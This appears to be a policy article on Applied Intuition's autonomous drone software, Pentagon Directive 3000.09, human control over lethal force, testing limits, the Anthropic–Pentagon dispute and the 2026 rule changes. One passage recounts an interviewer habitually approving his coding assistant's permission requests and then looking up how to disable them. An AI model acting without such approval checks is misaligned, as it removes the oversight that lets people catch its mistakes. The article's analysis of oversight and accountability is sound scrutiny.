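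A drone's category depends on the order it receives. An operator might mark one boat on a screen and leave the drone to follow it through traffic, or mark six boats sailing together and let several drones divide them up. Both weapons would be semi-autonomous, since a particular flotilla counts as a specific target group. An order to attack any boat of that type in the strait would make the weapon autonomous, even if the recognition program were identical. Engineers could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous by removing the step at which it waits for a person to pick a target.

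AeroVironment and Applied Intuition promise "operator oversight" of the Mayhem 10, a phrase that could describe either kind of weapon. An operator might approve each attack, or might watch several drones and intervene only to stop a mistake. In the second case, if the software selected the targets, the drones would be operator-supervised autonomous weapons and would need senior review.

Jamming makes the ambiguity more serious because an operator who has lost contact can neither approve nor stop an attack. The drone could turn back, continue toward a target the operator had already selected, or find a target by itself. Both companies advertise performance against jamming, but neither specifies in its announcements which of these the drone would do.

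### What the company has said about human control

Younis's most direct reported position on autonomous weapons comes from a Stanford seminar published in July 2024. According to Recall's *Stanford Seminar* (2024), an automated summary of the video, the speaker considered it necessary to be able to develop lethal autonomous weapons and thought policy debates should determine when and how to use them. The summary does not name the speaker. Younis was the main guest, so the view is probably his, but Stanford's *The Future of National Security Depends on Commercial Businesses* also lists remarks by Joe Felter and Steve Blank.

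There is a good argument for leaving the decision to public debate, since elected officials and commanders answer for the use of force and few people would want a software vendor to set the rules of war. But a company that builds the capability first also affects that debate, because officials then have a finished product to consider and rivals have a reason to match it. Applied Intuition itself said that buying EpiSci would strengthen "our role in shaping U.S. defense policy", but it did not say what policy on autonomous weapons it would support.

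In August 2024, in Axios' *Jason Brown*, Brown called software and data "the weapons that matter most". Asked when robots alone would wage wars, he said never, or when humans were no longer around, because war is "still very much a human endeavor". In that answer he predicted that people will remain involved in war, but left open whether they will approve individual attacks.

In written testimony later that year, Ludwig addressed targeting more directly, naming aided and automatic target recognition among the technologies that could "greatly benefit the warfighter". His example came from the war in Ukraine, in which Russian forces had laid tires on their aircraft to confuse attacking drones. He argued that without rapid retraining, Ukraine's software could not "recognize and destroy" the aircraft. He also wanted the Pentagon to field autonomous systems "that the warfighter, DOD, Congress,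 and the public can trust".

The testimony does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human control over force, partly because the hearing was about how the Pentagon buys technology. Still, Ludwig chose to discuss both public trust and software that finds things to destroy, so a sentence on who would authorize the attack would have been relevant.

In its February 2025 account of the EpiSci purchase, Applied Intuition promises "ethical leadership in defense technology", which it describes as deterring conflict, testing rigorously and hiring people who share its values. The description includes no rule about the use of force. Dan Javorsek, EpiSci's president, said the aim was to avoid war through "a credible capability to punish aggression". Deterrence is a reason to build effective weapons whether or not they require human approval before using force.

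Younis came closest to stating a principle on human control in May 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Qasar Younis on Applied Intuition's path* (2025), he argued that a car can stop after a bad decision, but a fighter jet cannot take back a lethal one. He therefore considered human-machine teaming necessary in defense, and described it as one person managing several autonomous machines. The digest is another automated summary, so his exact words are uncertain here too.

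The irreversibility of killing is a real reason for human involvement, but the argument leaves open what the person must do. A pilot who approves every shot is part of a team with the machines, and so is an operator who launches ten drones and watches them choose targets. Article 36's standard of meaningful human control would require a fresh judgment for each attack, while Younis's reported remarks include no such requirement.

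By December 2025, Younis was stressing speed. In the announcement with SNC, he said the Pentagon was moving "from experimentation to operational autonomy" and that battlefield autonomy was "ready for deployment now". In July 2026, Brown promised "operator oversight" for the Mayhem 10. This is the company's most specific public commitment about a strike drone, but it leaves unclear whether the operator must approve a strike.

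Applied Intuition's *Physical AI Built for Modern Defense*, the company's main page for military customers, promises to put "users back in control" in a phrase about "breaking vendor lock", meaning a customer's dependence on a single supplier. Ludwig had similarly recommended to Congress that the Pentagon own its data and license software from several companies. Being able to change suppliers gives a military more power over its contractors, but it may not give operators more control over a drone in flight.

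None of these statements mentions Directive 3000.09, and a web search for the company's name and "3000.09" turned up no company page. Applied Intuition has not said publicly how it would classify its strike software or whether any product has needed senior review, though it may well discuss the policy with customers in private.

### What testing can and cannot settle

The company has said much more about reliability, its oldest business. In its account of the EpiSci purchase, it argues that simulation can build confidence in tactics "that cannot be tested in the open", because live trials might reveal them to an enemy. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

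If software makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. This conclusion holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Testing the software on a million simulated aircraft with bare wings would reveal little about how it handles aircraft with tires on their wings.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this problem. When a system contains AI whose workings testers cannot inspect, its performance in untested situations is unknown. The department therefore recommends combining extensive simulation with live trials, tests by people trying to defeat the system, and continued testing after delivery. It also requires testers to validate a simulation for a particular use. Evidence that a simulator accurately predicts how a truck handles mud does not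 show that it can predict whether a drone will mistake a fishing boat for a warship.

Ludwig told Congress that the company releases software every five weeks, and his Ukrainian example shows why speed matters when an enemy adapts. But a model that has learned to recognize aircraft covered with tires may have become worse at something else. The directive requires the military to retest weapons after such changes, so how quickly they can be updated safely depends on testing as well as programming.

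Even when an error rate is well measured, the consequences of the errors depend on how the software is used. If five of 1,000 vessels in a busy strait were hostile, software that correctly classified 99% of both hostile and harmless vessels would probably flag all five hostile ones and about ten harmless ones. On a bridge display, the ten false alarms would be a nuisance, but sailors could check them. A drone allowed to attack whatever the software flagged would have about twice as many harmless targets as hostile ones. Someone has to decide which errors are acceptable for each use.

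Supporters of autonomy can reply that people also misidentify targets, and that requiring human approval may do harm if software makes fewer mistakes. Test results are relevant to that argument if they compare people and software on the same task under realistic conditions. But they would not show that an attack was lawful or wise. A correctly identified warship may be surrendering or next to a ferry, and a commander may have reasons to let it pass that no recognition test includes.

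Testing can do more for human control once the military has specified what the human role should be. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too vague to test, and "operator oversight" is an example. Engineers can test, including under jamming, a requirement that a drone not attack until an operator has selected the target. They can also test a requirement that an order to abort take effect within two seconds. A vendor can help the military choose requirements by stating publicly which ones its software can meet.

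The department also acknowledges that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature. This is a particular problem for the teaming Younis described. If ten drones each need a decision from one operator within the same minute, the operator has an average of six seconds for each. A trial could measure how many wrong targets the operator catches in that time. The Pentagon would still have to decide how many the operator could acceptably miss, and whether the drones must wait when the operator needs longer.

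## Critics of Silicon Valley's weapons work, and the rule changes of 2026

A few years before Applied Intuition won its first defense contracts, people in Silicon Valley had fought over whether to do such work. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. When Google's part became public in 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

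The revolt changed one company's conduct for about seven years, but Maven continued with other contractors. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09, described today's version to Schneider as a dashboard for senior commanders that combines open and classified information about enemy forces. He said its recommendations may become increasingly specific.

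### Venture capital and the pressure for speed

Some critics object to how investors fund the new weapons companies. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025) that venture capital brings its own practices into military affairs. Venture funds need a few of their companies to grow enormously, which rewards bold promises and fast expansion and discourages caution. The anthropologist Roberto González warned in a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project that the same pressures encourage the military to field technology before anyone has tested it enough.

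*AI*, a book-length investigation by Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) for the group info.nodes, describes a market "dominated by opaque actors", in which traditional institutional funds still provide most of the support and risk-tolerant venture investors back a wave of fast-moving startups.

Horowitz answers that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, because soldiers die when weapons fail. That is a good reason to expect militaries to be careful about weapons that miss or attack their own side, but a weaker reason to expect the same care about civilians, who are harmed by a different kind of failure.

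A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that, by officials' own account, military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force, so a defense company would face pressure from the Pentagon to move quickly even if its investors were patient.

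The introduction to the info.nodes book names two European firms, Helsing and ICEYE, as examples of the new defense companies, but does not mention Applied Intuition. The argument about incentives still broadly fits Applied Intuition, whose venture investors valued it at $15 billion in 2025. The company also advertises its speed, including the ten days it took to automate an Army truck. But quick work on a truck that follows routes is not evidence of haste with weapons, and the published accounts of that project do not show that the company skipped a test. The complaint about opacity has more support, because the company has not said how it would classify its strike software under the directive.

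### Reliability, precision and jamming

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that much of today's AI is too unreliable for targeting. Its 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, warns that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, make hard-to-predict errors, and that an enemy could tamper with the models through their training data.

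Horowitz largely agrees about language models, and doubts that a weapon built on one would pass the Pentagon's review. He defends narrower systems, such as an image classifier trained on Russian tanks and loaded onto a drone. The drone flies to an area and attacks when an object it sees matches what the classifier was trained to recognize. AI Now's argument does not automatically apply to such a classifier. Anyone applying it to Applied Intuition's ship-recognition software would first have to show that the software relies on a general-purpose model. Narrow classifiers have their own failures, as the tires on Russian aircraft showed.

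Supporters of autonomous weapons also say that they make war more precise. Horowitz compares modern weapons with the area bombing of the Second World War, and points out that a radar-homing missile already flies to its target without supervision, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. He finds the ethical case against a machine unpersuasive if it hits a chosen target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a person remains accountable.

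Signorelli, who wrote the info.nodes chapter on definitions, thinks such comparisons leave out what has changed. Older weapons reacted to a fixed physical signal such as heat, sound or pressure. Newer ones use probabilities calculated from complex data to select whom to strike, where and when. The distinction is less sharp than Signorelli suggests, since the decades-old Harpy drone also selected among radars, but the newer weapons' selections are much harder to predict and check.

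More accurate weapons don't prevent strikes on targets chosen by mistake. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that U.S. records labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The best practical argument for autonomy is that it can keep drones working when their signals are jammed. Russian jamming cut Ukrainian pilots off from their attack drones so often that the pilots tried guiding the drones through kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Horowitz says some Ukrainian drones can now fly the last kilometer without a pilot's control, perhaps using a library of approved targets. Tan cites Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight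 after losing the signal.

People often use these cases to defend more autonomy than the cases support. A drone can remain a semi-autonomous weapon if it completes an attack on a target its operator selected. To justify letting it search for new targets, a military would have to show that jamming prevents operators from selecting any target beforehand, which may sometimes be true. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia has already fielded a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without any contact with an operator.

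The industry also cites rivals' weapons when it argues that its own would deter war. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded Shield AI, presents AI-piloted aircraft as a way to discourage an enemy from starting a war. But Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes killing, and therefore going to war, easier. Both effects are plausible and can occur together, since the same drones could deter a strong enemy and make a government more willing to attack a weak one.

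Tseng also told TechCrunch in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous, because "Congress doesn't want that". Less than two years later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Rubber stamps and responsibility

Requiring a person to approve each target does not satisfy every critic. Carrer and colleagues point to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest targets in Gaza, and write that human oversight of them is often a "multi-second rubber stamp". If a person approves each target, such a system is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition. But a commander who studies an area for an hour before releasing an autonomous weapon may exercise much more judgment than someone who approves a list of targets in seconds.

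Horowitz shares this worry. He fears automation bias, the tendency to trust software more than its record justifies, most of all among senior leaders who use tools like Maven. Troops in the field have procedures, training and strong personal reasons to get things right, and their leaders may have none of these. Schneider, interviewing him, described falling into the habit himself. He kept approving his coding assistant's requests for permission to act, and eventually looked up how to turn the requests off.

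Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, accepts in his book *Army of None* (2018) that machines might obey the laws of war better than some soldiers do, because they do not get angry or seek revenge. But he also recalls a girl of five or six who circled his Army Ranger team in Afghanistan with a few goats while scouting for the Taliban. The law probably allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody considered it. A machine that followed only the law might have fired, which is a reason to keep people involved even where software identifies targets more accurately.

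Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Human Rights Watch made the legal case in a 2015 report, also called *Mind the Gap*. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it, and he may be unable to foresee what the software will do. Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer, because US law protects military contractors from many such claims. This last point would apply to Applied Intuition if its software contributed to an unlawful strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) still considered the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability after the Pentagon revised it.

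Horowitz replies that commanders are responsible for the use of force whatever the weapon, from a bow and arrow to a drone swarm. He adds that this responsibility comes from the laws of war and separate Pentagon rules, and would remain however the directive was rewritten.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a rule can make a commander answerable for everything a weapon does and a court can still find that he committed no crime. In a case Tan describes, aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a commander sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one and unlawfully hit something else, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Under Horowitz's principle, he is the person to question,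 but that does not show he was at fault.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the debate turned to who should set limits on the military's use of AI. On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth labeled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented".

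Anthropic's position on weapons was narrower than the uproar suggested. Horowitz says the company considered autonomous weapons sensible in principle but thought its own models were not ready for them. He agrees with that judgment, though he complains that nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons". As far as he knows, the Pentagon was not asking to use Claude in such weapons, so the dispute was over a possible future request.

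He also has some sympathy for drawing the line according to where a model runs. A weapon that has lost contact with its operators cannot use a model in a distant data center, so a company that offers its model only through the cloud can be fairly sure that the model is not choosing targets aboard an autonomous weapon, though it might still help plan the attack. Applied Intuition could not use this distinction for its drone software, which it sells partly on the promise that the software keeps working when an enemy disrupts communications.

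Applied Intuition has not published a limit like Anthropic's. Younis reportedly believes that public policy should determine when and how to use lethal autonomous weapons, and there is a strong democratic argument for that. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not a software executive. If suppliers could veto military operations, unelected people would make decisions about national defense, perhaps in the middle of a war. Companies can also easily withdraw their promises, as Google did.

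The other side also appeals to democratic principles. A free society does not normally force people to build weapons they object to, and a supplier that states its terms openly lets the government buy elsewhere. Government policy is also not the same as a public decision, because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote and waive its senior review, though the law now requires notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's summary of the provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Anthropic's refusal made the public aware of a question that officials and contractors would otherwise have settled in private.

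Schneider asked Horowitz what a supplier should do if it doubts that officials will obey the law. Horowitz said such doubt would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. That seems too absolute, because a company might trust the military with logistics or translation but doubt its judgment about one dangerous use, and a contract term lets the company refuse only that use.

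Still, a contractual limit covers only one company's product, and a competitor's product can replace it. Leaving the matter to government is better in principle, but only if the public can see the rules and its representatives can change them. The rules were being revised in 2026.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that firmly favors government control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions lasting at most a year. The policy's democratic justification is that trust in the military depends on an unbroken line of accountability from elections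 through civilian leaders to the troops. The headline of Freedberg (2026), *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, links the memorandum to the Anthropic dispute.

A supplier would now find it very hard to sell to the Pentagon on Anthropic's terms. The memorandum also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which matters to Applied Intuition because it releases software every five weeks.

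The same document required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review the policy every year. It does not specify whether the rules on human judgment should become stricter or looser, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A missile that searches for its target while out of contact would fit that definition poorly after launch, so the Pentagon would have to explain in the new directive how the requirement applies to such weapons.

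News searches in early December 2026 found no report of a revised directive following the order, though the Pentagon could have finished one without publicity.

While the update was pending, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This repeats a misunderstanding that the people who wrote the directive have spent years correcting, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, also rejects it. The official may have meant only that somebody always activates the weapon. If the official meant that a person approves every engagement, that is a much stricter rule than the directive set at the time.

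Congress could settle the question by law, and Horowitz would welcome a statute that puts people at the center of decisions to use force. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review process into law, along with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is more specific than the directive about what that phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records would help investigators in a case like Tan's scattered tanks. The directive allows weapons designed to work under jamming, but a strict reading of the draft's supervision rule might exclude them.

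The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would do much of the work of checking that weapons perform as expected. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion and mostly tells it to consider the same issues when it updates the directive. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

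### A new command and the talks in Geneva

The Pentagon is reorganizing to buy and use many more drones. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo called for sending Trump the choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to begin operating by October 1.

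A new command of this kind needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate committee had proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the disagreement may be more about the command's powers than about whether it should exist. The new command's approved mission is to work with industry to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment, though the command would still have to follow the directive.

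Companies that sell autonomy software would gain a large customer set up to buy it. Owen West, who leads the project, is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit. That Pentagon office ran the Army's project on software for robotic vehicles, for which Applied Intuition supplied testing tools.

International rules are developing more slowly. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years negotiating a possible accord on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts was already discussing draft text in 2025, according to Tan. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that any rules could be binding or optional.

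Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries wanted to open negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. They failed because any single country can block a decision in the forum, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

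Both descriptions are fair. The talks will continue toward a possible accord by 2028, but they require consensus, so the countries building these weapons can veto its contents. Even a binding treaty would apply only to the states that joined it. Until at least 2028, and perhaps long afterward, the limits on how the US military may use software like Applied Intuition's will come mainly from the existing laws of war, Congress and the Pentagon's own directive.
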